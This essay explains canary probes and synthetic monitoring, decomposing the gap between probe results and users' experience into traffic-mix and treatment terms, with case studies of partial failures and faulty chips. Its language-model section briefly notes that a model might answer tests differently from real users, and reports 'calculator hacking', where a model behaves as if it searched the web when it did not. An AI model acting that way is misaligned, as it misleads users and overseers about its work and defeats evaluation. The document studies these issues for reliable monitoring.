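# When scheduled test requests stop predicting how a live system treats its users

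## What is a canary test in production?

A canary test in production is a scripted request that the operator of a software service sends to the live system, usually on a schedule, to check that it still works. Engineers call the system that people use "production" to distinguish it from the copies on which developers try things out. The request imitates something a user might do, such as logging in, running a search or asking a chatbot a question. A program then compares the result with the one the operator expects, and the test passes if they match.

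Such a request is also called a probe, and the practice is usually known as "synthetic monitoring". It is a form of black-box monitoring, which *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, defines as "testing externally visible behavior as a user would see it". A probe shows what a user would see only if the user would send the same request and the system would handle both requests the same way.

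### Two practices with one name

*Synthetic monitoring (canaries)*, a manual for an Amazon Web Services monitoring product, uses "canary" for the probe, a script that runs on a schedule and follows the same routes through the service as a customer. Google's *Canarying Releases* instead uses the word for the part of a live service that receives a change first, for a limited time, while the rest stays on the old version. In this process, called a canary release, the operator gives the new version to a small share of real users, compares it with the old one, and then either continues the rollout or reverses it.

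Both uses of the term come from the caged canaries that miners took underground. The birds are smaller than people and breathe faster, so gas overcame them first. The metaphor fits the release better than the probe, because a bad release harms some real users and an ordinary probe doesn't. A canary release exposes the new version to real traffic, meaning the requests that users and their software send, along with the history, accounts, files and timing attached to them. The contents of that traffic can't be known in advance, while the author of a probe already knows the right answer. Google's *Testing for Reliability* says that a canary release "isn't really a test" but a structured kind of user acceptance.

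(AI researchers have a further meaning for the word: the unique marker strings that they put in benchmark files, to find out later whether a model has trained on them. These have no connection with either practice.)

### The parts of a probe

*Synthetic Monitoring* (2017), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes in detail a probe for an online car marketplace. The site had millions of listings across a dozen countries and ran on nearly a hundred separate services. The script simulates a shopper saving listings to a list of favourites. It logs in and deletes any favourites left from the last run, so that the counter starts at zero. It then runs a filtered search, clicks the star on two of the results, and returns to the homepage, where the counter should now read two. An automated browser does this every five minutes. The results go to the team's dashboard, and for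 important features a failure can also alert the engineer on call.

The script always uses the same test account, so it has to clean up first, and two copies cannot run at once. It also adds the parameter "excluderequests=true" to the web address, and each service passes it on to the next. Any service that receives the parameter switches off its analytics and third-party scripts. This keeps the script, which saves two cars every five minutes, out of the sales statistics. But it also means that the site runs slightly different code for the script than for shoppers, so the test would not detect a third-party script that froze the page.

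How often to send a probe depends on how quickly the operator needs to know about a failure. AWS lets customers run one as often as every minute. Google says more than one or two checks a minute is probably unnecessary for a website that can tolerate about nine hours of downtime a year.

It also matters where test requests come from and where they are sent. Many monitoring tools send them from one fixed place, although some use several, according to an article from USENIX, an association for computer systems researchers and engineers. Google's *Practical Alerting from Time-Series Data* describes Prober, an in-house tool that engineers can aim at either the public web address or the servers behind the load balancer, which spreads incoming requests across them. By testing both, the team can tell a failure in one data centre from a failure that reaches users.

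A canary test also needs a pass criterion, the rule that decides what counts as success. The simplest criterion requires only that the server reply with the status code 200, which means "OK". Prober can also inspect the contents of the reply, which helps because a server can return a 200 with the wrong page. On the AWS product, according to the AWS news blog, a script passes if it runs to the end and fails if it raises an exception, so the test is only as strict as the checks in the script.

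Some user actions are awkward to imitate. A probe that places an order may charge a card, and a probe that edits a record changes live data. The USENIX article recommends dedicated test accounts, clean-up jobs and the dummy cards that payment companies provide, but says that where none of these will do, the test may be unsuitable for the live system. The Guardian's *Testing in Production* describes a script that tests the newspaper's publishing tools by publishing a simple piece of content on the live website and then taking it down. Billing systems are harder to test. Google calls artificial traffic on them potentially dangerous, and points out that leaving out the dangerous parts reduces what the test covers. Operators who leave those parts out will have the thinnest coverage of some of the functions where faults harm users most.

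### Why operators use probes

The simplest reason to use probes is that users are not always there. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* describes a service that receives ten requests an hour and aims to get 99.9% of them right. Over thirty days that is 7,200 requests, of which about seven may fail. A single failure raises the hourly error rate to 10% and uses up 13.9% of the month's allowance, though the cause may be a brief fault that doesn't justify waking an engineer. At night there may be no requests at all, and a broken service with no users produces no errors. Probes supply a steady signal in both situations.

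Canary tests also reveal faults that the service's own logs cannot, because a server logs only the requests that reach it. If the internet's address system is sending visitors to the wrong place, the logs show only less traffic, while a test request from outside fails just as a visitor's would.

If a canary test succeeds at two o'clock and fails at three, the engineer can look for a change in the system, because the request was the same both times. Unlike most real requests, the test also comes with a correct answer written beforehand, so a program can check the response.

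There is also a psychological reason. Daniel O'Dea, an engineer at the software company Atlassian, spent four years on a monitoring tool that thirty to forty of its teams use. In the abstract of the conference talk *Synthesizing Sanity with, and in Spite of, Synthetic Monitoring*, O'Dea (2024) writes that passing tests give a "uniquely intuitive kind of psychological safety" because they look like a person using the product successfully. When the tests fail, people often blame the tests. Teams may therefore trust passing results more than failing ones, even though a passing result can be wrong.

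Google acknowledges that, even for a moderately complex service, engineers can imitate only a small portion of the kinds of request that users make. A fault that affects users but not the artificial requests is a missed failure, and Google warns that the successful artificial requests then hide the users' errors. Suppose the operator adds 990 artificial requests an hour to that ten-requests-an-hour service and counts everything together. If half of the users' requests now fail, the combined error rate is 0.5%.

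### How probes differ from tests before release

Developers normally test software on a separate copy before they release it, often with much the same scripts they later run on the live system. Repeating those requests after release is useful because, as Google points out, the two environments differ. The earlier test probably ran the new server against a fake database, while the live server sits behind a load balancer and talks to a real database, and other teams update those parts on their own schedules. Nobody has tested that live combination before. So when a probe fails on a request that passed before release, something differs between the two environments, and unless the engineers already know what, the site is probably broken. This problem was acute at the car marketplace, where teams released each of their hundred or so services several times a day and could hardly reproduce every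 combination in advance.

The USENIX article notes that the tests developers run before release are usually much more comprehensive than the monitors that run afterwards, and every extra monitor costs money each time it runs. The monitors test the real system, but their requests are as artificial as those in the pre-release tests.

### Probing a language model

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, such as the answers in a chat assistant. Operators can probe one the same way they probe a website, by sending fixed prompts to the live service and scoring the replies. A simple rule can score a reply when the right answer is short and definite. Otherwise, operators commonly have another model score the reply against a list of what a good one must contain. Replies to the same prompt can vary between runs, so Microsoft advises running the same evaluation several times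 to see how much they vary.

Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, offers scheduled evaluation on test datasets separately from continuous evaluation, which scores a sample of the replies that real users received. Microsoft recommends scheduled runs because quality can drift when user behaviour shifts or a new model version arrives. That seems right for new model versions, but a fixed test set cannot reveal a shift in what users ask, because its questions stay the same.

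Some probes of language models check whether the model has changed, rather than whether its answers are right. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 commercial model services every hour for more than four months. Their method sends the single letter "x" as a prompt and asks for one token (a word or piece of a word), along with the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely candidates. A statistical test then compares those probabilities with earlier ones. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, this costs about 14 cents a year, and in laboratory trials it could detect a single step of extra training. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a similar monitor that compares a service with its own baseline every few hours. Both are good at detecting that something has changed, but they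 don't measure whether the change made the answers better or worse for users.

Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026), in *PRISM*, come closer to checking for good service. They work at Yellow.ai, whose platform runs customer-service bots, and their system tests each bot daily on a set of scripted customer conversations. A judge model reads each transcript and the log of the bot's actions, and passes the bot only if it met every criterion, such as looking up the product before asking why the customer wanted to cancel. These tests have the script, schedule and pass criterion of a probe, but they are not quite probes because they run in a simulator, with canned replies from the company's databases, instead of on the live system. The paper nonetheless reports 99% "production reliability" across 35 bots. That figure is the share of daily test runs that found no failures, with 21 runs for each bot, and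 it includes no conversations with customers.

### A running example

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant and sends it the same 200 short prompts every hour. A rule or a second model marks each reply as a pass or a fail, and an alarm sounds if more than 2% fail in any hour. The prompts all come from one test account with no earlier conversations and no uploaded files. The alarm stays silent for a month. The company now has 144,000 marked replies, nearly all of them good, and would like to conclude that its users are getting good answers too.

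Users may be asking for things the test prompts don't cover. The traffic mix is the share of each kind of request in the real traffic or in the probe set. If a third of real requests come with a long document and none of the 200 prompts does, the assistant could lose the ability to read documents without setting off the alarm. Even if the prompts matched the real mix perfectly when the company wrote them, they may not match it a year later, because users change what they ask.

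The prompts can also become too familiar. Engineers see the same 200 every day, and when one fails, they fix whatever made that one fail. Copies of the prompts and their ideal answers may end up in the training data for the company's next model. Eventually the assistant does very well on the 200 but perhaps no better than before on questions worded slightly differently.

Finally, the system may treat the same words differently depending on who sends them. The test account might get a faster server or skip a filter that applies to customers, much as the car marketplace's probe skipped the third-party scripts. A language model might also distinguish tests from real conversations and answer them differently. Better prompts alone would not fix this, because the company could send a customer's exact question from the test account and get a good answer that the customer never received.

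## When does a passing probe say anything about users?

The company in the running example has a month of good test results and wants to know how often its users get a bad reply. If it estimates that rate from the tests, the error can be split algebraically into two parts. One part comes from the tests sending different requests than users do, and the other from the system handling the same requests differently for tests and users.

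### Splitting the gap in two

All requests can be sorted into types, such as short chats and long sessions that a user has resumed. For each type c, p(c) is its share of users' requests and q(c) is its share of the probes. Within that type, r(c) is the failure rate for users' requests and s(c) is the failure rate for probes. The overall failure rate is Σp(c)r(c) for users and Σq(c)s(c) for probes, where Σ means the sum over all types.

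Now imagine a third rate, Σq(c)r(c), which is what the probes would show if the system treated them exactly like users. Subtracting this rate and adding it back changes nothing, but it splits the gap into two parts:

user rate − probe rate = Σ[p(c) − q(c)]r(c) + Σq(c)[r(c) − s(c)]

The sum containing p − q is the mix term, the error that arises because users and probes ask for different things. The sum containing r − s is the treatment term, the error that arises because the same kind of request fails at different rates depending on who sends it. Demographers compare death rates in much the same way. One country may have a higher death rate than another because its people are older, or because people of the same age die more often there.

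Treatment includes how the response is judged as well as how the service handles the request. If the service returns a wrong page that satisfies a lenient test script but not a user, it counts as a success in s and a failure in r.

The operator knows q and s and can usually estimate p from its logs. It sends probes because it doesn't know r. So a passing result supports a conclusion about users only if there is outside reason to think both terms are small, or at least that their sum is small.

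The mix term is zero if the shares match or if every type of request fails at the same rate. The second condition helps to explain why probes work better on simple systems. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) says that regular probing works well for something like a network, which "just" sends and receives packets. Google's office applications have hundreds of types of operation, and searching a few documents is very different work from searching millions. After years of effort, Google's engineers still could not fully represent the real workload with probes. In one Gmail outage, the system that serves attachments failed, but operations that didn't involve an attachment mostly worked normally.

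Differences in traffic mix caused problems for developers long before chat assistants existed. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a large industrial system whose reliability in a beta test, a trial before general release, differed from what its developers expected from earlier tests. The paper attributes the difference to the system's "operational profile", the software engineering term for the traffic mix.

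### The running example in numbers

Suppose 90% of users' requests are short chats, which fail 1% of the time, and 10% are long resumed sessions, which fail 20% of the time. The overall failure rate for users is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. All the company's probes are short chats. If the system handles them like users' short chats, they fail 1% of the time. If the test account gets better conditions, such as a less busy server, they might fail 0.5% of the time.

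| | Probe rate | Gap to users' 2.9% | Mix term | Treatment term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on the users' path | 1.0% | 1.9 points | 1.9 points | 0 |
| Probes on a healthier path | 0.5% | 2.4 points | 1.9 points | 0.5 points |

The mix term is 1.9 points in both rows. Short chats contribute (0.9 − 1) × 1% = −0.1 points, and long sessions contribute (0.1 − 0) × 20% = 2.0 points. The rate for users is well above the alarm's 2% threshold, but the alarm does not go off because it counts only probes.

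These rates count each request equally. Hauer and colleagues report that the most active users of Google's office suite are about a thousand times more active than the least active ones, so a rate over all requests mostly describes the heavy users. An operator who cares about each user equally has to weight p by user, and a probe set that matches the request-weighted p may not match the user-weighted one.

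The two terms can also have opposite signs. Suppose the company overcorrects and makes half of its probes long sessions, still on the healthier path, where every failure rate is half of what users get. The probes now fail at 5.25%, which is 2.35 points above the users' rate. The mix term is −7.6 points and the treatment term is +5.25. If the company then moves the probes to the users' path and changes nothing else, the probe rate rises to 10.5%, even further from the users' rate. The two overall rates may therefore match closely only because the terms happen to cancel.

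(The size of each term depends on the order of the split. One can just as well measure the mix term with the probes' failure rates and the treatment term with the users' shares, which in this case gives −3.8 and +1.45 points. The total is the same.)

The split also depends on how the company defines a type. If it files everything under "chats", the shares match perfectly and the whole gap is in the treatment term. If it makes the sender's account part of the type, no probe has the same type as any user's request, and the whole gap is in the mix term. It seems most useful to define the type by whatever an operator could copy into a probe, such as the wording, the length and the attached files. What the system does because of the sender then belongs to treatment. Under this definition, the operator can fix the mix by changing which requests the probes send, and the treatment by changing how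 those requests are sent.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured both kinds of error at OpenAI: error from the test set-up and error from the mix of conversations. In their method, deployment simulation, a new model writes the next reply in recent real conversations, and the researchers count the misbehaviour to forecast its rate after release. To isolate the first error, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in conversations from its own release. The mix was then the same, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the set-up. To isolate the second, they kept the set-up and swapped in conversations from the time of GPT-5.2.

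The set-up caused most of the largest errors. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. With a perfect set-up, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. But this study left little room for a mix error because it used real conversations that were at most a few months old, an advantage that hand-written probes don't have.

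### How much harm can a mismatched mix do?

An operator who can compare the two mixes but doesn't know the users' failure rates can still set an upper limit on the mix term. That limit is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. For a list of request types, it is half the sum of the absolute differences in share. In the running example, the shares of short chats and long sessions each differ by 0.1, so the distance is 0.1.

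If the system treats both groups alike, this distance limits how much their failure rates can differ. The distance is the largest difference in probability over all events, and a request failing is one of those events. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses the same step to show that, as long as the right answers stay fixed, a machine learning model's error rates on two sets of data differ by at most the total variation distance between them. The distance does not limit the treatment term, because two identical mixes can still get very different service.

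The actual mix term is usually much smaller than the distance. It equals the distance multiplied by the difference in failure rates between the types that the probes underrepresent and the types they overrepresent. Here that is 0.1 × (20% − 1%), or 0.019. It would reach its ceiling of 0.1 only if every long session failed and every short chat succeeded.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a related result for a classifier trained on one kind of data and used on another, such as a spam filter moved to a new user. Its error on the new data is at most its error on the old data, plus twice the total variation distance between the two, plus an allowance for differences in what counts as a right answer. They note that this distance covers every possible event, including many unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, and that nobody can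 estimate it accurately from a finite sample without assumptions about the distributions. They replace it with a narrower distance that counts only the kinds of event on which such classifiers can err, and which one can estimate by training a classifier to tell the two sets of data apart.

For rare failures, the ceiling is too high to be of much use. A service that aims to get 99.9% of requests right can fail on at most 0.1% of them. To guarantee that no more than that goes unseen because of the mix, the operator would need a distance of 0.001 or less. Even a distance of 0.01 allows 1,000 unseen failures per 100,000 requests, and calculator hacking occurred at 35 per 100,000. If one type of request makes up 0.5% of the traffic, never appears among the probes and always fails, it alone causes five times as many failures as the target allows.

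### Requests that the probes never include

Suppose the company learns from its logs that 10% of requests are long sessions, but has never probed one. Even if its probes get the same treatment as users, it can conclude only that the users' failure rate lies between 0.9%, if long sessions never fail, and 10.9%, if they always do. Sending ten times as many short chats would estimate the 1% failure rate for short chats more precisely but leave that range almost as wide. Reweighting the results to match the users' shares doesn't help either, because there are no results for long sessions.

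*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes the same separation for ordinary programs. It divides a program's inputs into regions and splits the possible error in an estimated failure rate into the uncertainty within sampled regions and the total share of unresolved regions. More sampling reduces the uncertainty. The method can also shrink the unresolved share without sampling, by analysing the code to determine how a whole region behaves at once. That works for programs with a readable branching structure, but I would not expect it to determine how a chat assistant handles long sessions.

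Results from several types of probe may not be enough to predict the result for an untested type. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, try to predict the effect of small loans in Bosnia from trials in six other countries. Their model has nine terms for local conditions, such as interest rates, but six countries supply at most five independent comparisons. More borrowers in those countries would make each comparison more precise but would not add another comparison.

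A small example of theirs also applies to probes. Suppose the company probes only short chats without a file, which fail at 1%, and long chats with a file, which fail at 2.2%. Users also send long chats without a file, but the probes can't show how much of the 1.2-point difference is due to length. Even if the effects of length and file add up, any division of the 1.2 points between them fits the data. If the company also assumes that neither feature changes the rate by more than one point, the failure rate for long chats without a file must be between 1.2% and 2%. That range depends partly on this assumption, which a sceptic can reject.

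The treatment term has a similar limit, because one can compare treatment only on requests that both groups send. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) study a model trained in West Virginia to predict whether people have jobs. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. Their method measures changes in outcomes only among the kinds of people common in both states, and has a separate term for kinds that were rare or absent in the training data. They suggest collecting data on those people.

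Having a language model play the users doesn't necessarily cover the behavior that scheduled test requests miss. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 such simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap in behavior. A simulator can do things that real users rarely do or leave out things that they do, and it is the omissions that let failures go undetected.

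### Level, direction and presence

So far the aim has been to learn what share of users' requests fail. Operators often want to know something easier, such as whether Tuesday's update made the service worse, or only whether there is a fault.

Probes can correctly show whether failures are rising or falling even when their failure rate is far from the users' rate. If an update doubles every failure rate, the rate for probes on the healthier path goes from 0.5% to 1%, and the users' rate goes from 2.9% to 5.8%. Probes get the direction wrong only if the gap between the two rates moves the opposite way from the probe rate, and by more. That can easily happen when an update helps one type of request and harms another. If it cuts failures in short chats by a fifth and doubles them in long sessions, the probe rate falls to 0.4% while the users' rate rises to 4.7%.

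Detecting that a fault is present requires even less of the probes. If a shared database breaks and 30% of all requests fail, about 60 of the company's 200 prompts will fail within the hour, and five failures are enough to trigger the alarm. The prompts can all be short chats, provided that they pass through the broken part. This is the best argument for simple probes, and it holds even for a probe set that would give a very poor estimate of users' failure rate.

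A passing probe is much weaker evidence than a failing one, because it rules out only the faults that would have made that probe fail. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* points out that a failing case shows that failure is possible but doesn't show whether the failure rate is acceptable.

Williams and colleagues score their forecasts on each of the three goals, and the results differ. Their automated audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, although the later forecast of its level in GPT-5.4 was far off. They also tested whether prompts that OpenAI had collected because earlier models misbehaved on them could predict the direction of change. In the 13 cases where the real rate of some forbidden content changed by at least half, these prompts gave the right direction 7 times, about as often as chance, while deployment simulation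 gave it 12 times. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but prompts chosen because they provoke failures are obviously an unrepresentative mix.

A distorted mix can still be the right choice for finding faults. If half of the company's prompts were long sessions, it would test long sessions 100 times an hour instead of the 20 justified by their share of the traffic, and it would notice a fault there sooner. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) gives a mathematical version of this trade-off. It starts from a program whose developers fix each fault as soon as a test reveals it. After T tests, a fault that causes frequent failures has probably been fixed, and one that causes very rare failures adds little to the chance of failure. The worst case lies between these extremes, and for N faults the chance of failure on the next run is at most N/(eT), where e is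 about 2.72.

Bishop then asks what happens to that limit when the mix changes. In a program with two equally long branches, the limit becomes 17 times as high if 99% of the tests go down one branch and users later divide evenly between the two. It doesn't rise if the tests divide evenly and 99% of users take one branch. Both results assume that every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault, and that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its code runs. Under those assumptions, tests that cover the code evenly protect against a change in the mix better than tests that copy today's users. But they don't measure today's failure rate, so an operator who wants that measurement as well as the protection should record the results for each type separately.

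### Which causes belong to which term

A fault in a function that the probes never use affects the mix term. So does a change in what users ask for, because p changes while q stays as the operator set it. If users start to expect a different answer to the same question, however, the result is a treatment error, because the mix stays the same and r rises while the probes keep passing by the old standard.

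Special test accounts, skipped filters and lenient pass criteria all mean that probes get different treatment from user requests, which creates a gap between probe results and users' experience. Evaluation awareness adds to that gap only if the model answers a probe differently from a user request, even if it recognises every probe.

The problem with over-familiar probes is usually how the system treats them, though it can look like a poor choice of prompts. The 200 prompts may still have the same mix of topics and lengths as real requests, but after fixes or training aimed at those particular prompts, they fail less often than users' requests of the same type, so s is lower than r. A fresh set of prompts with the same mix would reveal the difference.

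The equation's two terms, for mix and treatment, don't include sampling error. The equation uses true failure rates, which a finite number of probes can only estimate, so some gap would appear even if the probes matched the mix of user requests and the system treated both the same way. Sending more probes reduces sampling error but doesn't change the errors from mix and treatment.

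## Why do health checks pass while software fails its users?

A health check, the simplest kind of probe, tests whether a program is running and counts any prompt reply as a pass. Many programs also send heartbeats, short messages at regular intervals that show other machines that they are still running. Both methods detect crashes well, because a crashed program sends nothing, but they are bad at detecting partial failures, faults that break some functions of a running system and leave others working.

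Lou, Huang and Smith (2020), in *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*, studied 100 partial failures from five widely used systems: the Apache web server, the Cassandra database, the HDFS file system, the Mesos cluster manager and ZooKeeper, which other programs use to coordinate. They sampled 20 bug reports marked critical from each system, excluding complete crashes. In 48 of the 100 cases some function got stuck, and in another 17 one became so slow that users could barely use it. Fifteen failures were silent, meaning the system lost data or returned wrong results without reporting an error.

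Most of these faults needed a particular trigger. In 71 cases it was a specific condition in the environment, a specific input or a fault in another process. Microsoft's Office 365 mail service, an example from outside the sample, was out for eight hours because its antivirus engine got stuck on one suspicious message. A test email with harmless contents would not have had that effect. (The researchers left out bugs that testing had found, which probably raises the 71% figure, since faults that need no special trigger are the easiest to find in testing. Nor can a sample of bug reports show how often partial failures happen.)

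One of the HDFS failures shows how a probe can miss a fault. HDFS has a fast path for programs that read data stored on their own machine. The thread (a strand of work inside a program) that manages this path could quit by accident, and programs using the path then hung. Reads from other machines still worked, so a probe that read a file from another machine would have kept passing.

Partial failures were also slow to diagnose, often because the symptoms misled engineers. The median diagnosis took six days and five hours. In 68 cases, the program could not recover by itself, and someone had to restart or repair it.

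### A ZooKeeper leader that said it was fine

ZooKeeper runs on several machines, one of which is the leader. An operator can check a machine by sending it "ruok", and a healthy one replies "imok". In one outage, the leader still replied "imok" and exchanged heartbeats with the other machines while users' writes timed out.

The leader had been sending a copy of its data over the network. The code locks each record while sending it so that the record can't change partway through. A network problem made the send wait indefinitely, so the record stayed locked. Requests to change data piled up waiting for the lock, but the threads that handled health checks and heartbeats didn't need it and kept running. ZooKeeper is designed to replace a leader that crashes, but this one hadn't crashed. Engineers restarted it, but the problem soon came back.

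A probe that wrote a record and waited for confirmation should have timed out, as users' requests did. Lou and colleagues argue that writing a probe for each important function doesn't go far enough. A large program has many functions, some broken ones run in the background where no outside request reaches them directly, and many faults appear only with particular data.

### Checks made from the program's own code

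Their alternative is a tool called OmegaGen, which derives checkers from a program's source code. It starts with the loops that run for as long as the program does and follows every function they call. In those functions, it marks the operations whose success depends on their environment, such as writing to a disk, waiting for a lock or asking for memory. It then deletes nearly everything else, including sorting and arithmetic, because developers can test those just as well before release. It keeps only the operation that writes a record from the ZooKeeper function that caused the outage.

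To give the checker a record to write, OmegaGen adds small hooks to the original program. Each hook saves the values in use whenever the program reaches it, and the checker runs with those values, so it uses the data the live system is handling at the time. If the program hasn't reached the hook yet, the checker doesn't run.

The checkers run in the same process as the main program, alongside its normal work, so a memory shortage or failing disk affects both. If a checker raises an error or takes longer than four seconds by default, that indicates a possible fault. The tool can rerun the checker to rule out a temporary glitch, and it reports where in the code the checker failed.

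Running parts of a live program a second time is risky, so the checkers work on copies of the data, write to a separate file in the same folder, and reuse the results of the main program's reads. When the researchers switched these precautions off, the systems corrupted their saved data or crashed. The precautions also make the checks a little less realistic. For example, a checker replaces a network message with a simple ping by default.

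### What each detector caught

Lou and colleagues tested the derived checkers on 22 real failures in six systems. Each failure took them about a week to reproduce. The systems' built-in heartbeats could not handle partial failures at all, so the researchers wrote four stronger detectors for comparison. All of them ran every second.

| Detector | What it does | Failures caught, of 22 | Highest false alarm rate |
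|---|---|---|---|
| Derived checkers | Run reduced copies of the program's own operations | 20 | 1.2% of checks |
| Signal detector | Scans logs and health metrics | 11 | 9.6% |
| Resource detector | Watches memory, disks and threads | 9 | 6.3% |
| Client detector | Watches the responses that clients receive | 7 | Not reported |
| Synthetic requests | Call the program's functions with made-up requests | 3 | 0% |

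The synthetic requests are the closest to a probe, and they did worst. But many of the 19 failures they missed affected background work, such as clearing out old log files, which causes trouble for users only later. The client detector, which gives a rough idea of what was visible from outside, caught seven failures. The synthetic requests caught three of those seven and nothing else, so they missed more than half of the failures that clients could see.

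In one of the three cases, the synthetic requests detected the fault after 16 seconds, while the client detector took more than seven minutes. A bad disk had killed the Cassandra thread that saves new data, and unsaved data then slowly filled the memory. The synthetic requests also never raised a false alarm, even when the researchers overloaded the systems or injected brief errors that the systems could tolerate. An engineer could therefore trust this detector when it reported a failure, but learned little when it reported a pass.

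The derived checkers took a median of 4.2 seconds to detect a failure and missed two of the 22. In one, a new machine's name was missing from a file, so a job kept going back to a machine that the manager couldn't find. The broken step mostly built a data structure, an operation OmegaGen had classed as safe. The signal detector caught both missed failures, and the client detector also caught the one with the missing name, so the derived and hand-written detectors together covered all 22. The four hand-written detectors alone covered 14.

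At a false alarm rate of 1.2%, a single check that runs every second would raise about 43 false alarms an hour. The rate was zero during 12 hours of moderate load and rose only under stress. Rerunning failed checks and testing whether the fault affected a real function brought the highest rate down to 0.07%. The checkers also cut operations per second by 5.0% to 6.6%, compared with 0.2% to 3.2% for the synthetic requests. The researchers suggest running the checkers on only some machines.

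The 20-to-3 comparison was not a fair contest, because the same team built the tool and wrote the alternatives it was compared with. Seven of the 22 failures came from the study that had guided the tool's design, and eight of the tool's 20 catches depended on rules the team had added for particular systems. The synthetic requests might well have caught more failures if someone had put more work into them.

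The derived checkers also caught a bug that nobody had selected in advance, which is better evidence than catching a selected one. While the team was testing the latest version of ZooKeeper, the cluster sometimes hung and requests to create records timed out, but the administrators' tool still showed a working leader. The checkers reported the fault within five seconds and pointed to another place where the code sent data while holding a lock. Developers had overlooked this bug when they fixed the original one, and they confirmed and fixed it too.

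Derived checkers have a large gap in coverage because they miss silent failures. They detect an operation that hangs or raises an error, but not one that finishes on time with the wrong answer. A probe that checks the content of the reply can catch some of these errors.

### Using real callers as observers

Another approach uses no test requests. *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) builds on the fact that when one part of a system fails, the parts that call it usually detect the failure. During the ZooKeeper outage, a Cassandra database that depended on the service hit repeated timeouts. But programmers write such callers to handle errors by retrying or using an old result, not to report them to anyone who could act on them.

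The Panorama system detects failures by collecting reports from a component's callers. A tool analyses the source code, finds the places where one process or thread calls another, and inserts a hook at each that records whether the call worked. Machines share these records with other machines that use the same component. Panorama then groups the records by the kind of operation and takes a majority vote among the callers, so that it doesn't report a healthy component as failed because of one faulty caller. Grouping by operation also lets it report that writes are failing while reads succeed.

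An early version of Huang and colleagues' failure detector missed a real failure in ZooKeeper. A corrupted message had made ZooKeeper try to use far too much memory, which killed the thread that prepares requests but left the rest of the program running. Other threads could still place requests in the queue for that thread, so every caller recorded a success. The queue had room for about two billion requests and would not have filled up for a very long time. The researchers fixed this by marking such a call as pending until evidence arrives that the work is done, and by counting too many pending calls against the component. A probe that passes when the service accepts a request has the same weakness. It should pass only when it receives the finished result.

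Panorama detected all 15 real failures it was tested on, each in less than seven seconds. The other detectors tested caught only one, after 86 seconds. In a 25-hour run without faults, 705 of Panorama's 797,219 verdicts were "unhealthy", all in the first 22 seconds, while the system was starting up. Running it reduced speed by less than 3%. When many callers were overloaded at once, it wrongly attributed their delays to the healthy leader.

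These results look much better than those of the client detector in the later study, which Lou and colleagues based on Panorama. That detector caught 7 of 22 faults. The HDFS fault with the fast path appears in both evaluations, and only Panorama caught it. The difference is partly that the client detector monitored only responses to clients, whereas Panorama also uses observations from threads and processes inside the system, which are closer to the fault.

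Because the callers are real, their requests reflect the mix in actual use and the system handles them normally. But Panorama has no evidence about a function nobody is using, and it also depends on callers recognising failures. An error message or a timeout is easy to recognise, but a wrong number in the right format usually isn't.

### Chips that give wrong answers

Computer chips can calculate something wrongly and leave no error in any log, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes a processor at Meta that calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156.24. As a result, rows went missing from a database, even though the program was working as its developers had written it.

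About one device in a thousand at Meta has a fault of this kind, making such faults much more common than the random errors caused by cosmic rays, which engineers had reduced to about one per million devices. But the number of faulty chips doesn't measure how much harm they do. Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025), some of them Meta engineers, note that no public data exist on how often such chips corrupt a program's results in large fleets.

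A faulty chip still gets most calculations right, partly because of timing. A processor has a fixed time for each step, and the signals for a calculation must pass through a chain of tiny switches within that time. If one switch is slightly slow, only calculations that use it can go wrong, and perhaps only when the signal has to change in a particular way. Dixit and colleagues give the example of a chip that gets 3 times 5 right but returns 10 for 3 times 4. A test that only checked 3 times 5 would miss the fault, even if it ran a million times.

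Whether a chip calculates correctly depends on its operating conditions too. Voltage and clock speed change with the workload, and some spots in a data centre get hotter than others because of what neighbouring servers are doing. Either change can make a weak circuit fail, so the same calculation can succeed in one building and fail in another. Chips also wear out. In one experiment, engineers at Meta ran the same calculations on a device every day, and it passed for six months before it failed. A pass therefore shows only that the chip did those calculations correctly under the conditions at the time.

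Suppose the company with the chat assistant has 1,000 servers, one of them has a faulty chip, and each request goes to a random server. The chance that any of the 200 hourly prompts reaches the faulty server is about 18%. That prompt must then trigger the fault, and the pass criterion must be strict enough to reject the bad reply. Even then, one failure in 200 is 0.5%, below the 2% that sets off the alarm. Meanwhile, the faulty server handles one in every thousand requests from users.

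### Three ways to find a faulty chip

Meta has used three methods, which differ in how close they get to real work. The first, Fleetscanner, runs calculations with known answers on machines that are out of service for maintenance, such as a software upgrade or a repair. Its tests take about a minute on average. The second, Ripple, runs tests lasting a fraction of a second on machines that are busy with live work. Longer or heavier tests would slow down the applications running beside them.

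Dixit and colleagues compared the two on a large group of defects in one family of processor faults, using about three years of data.

| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | During maintenance | Beside live work |
| Tests | 68 million in total | 2.5 billion a month |
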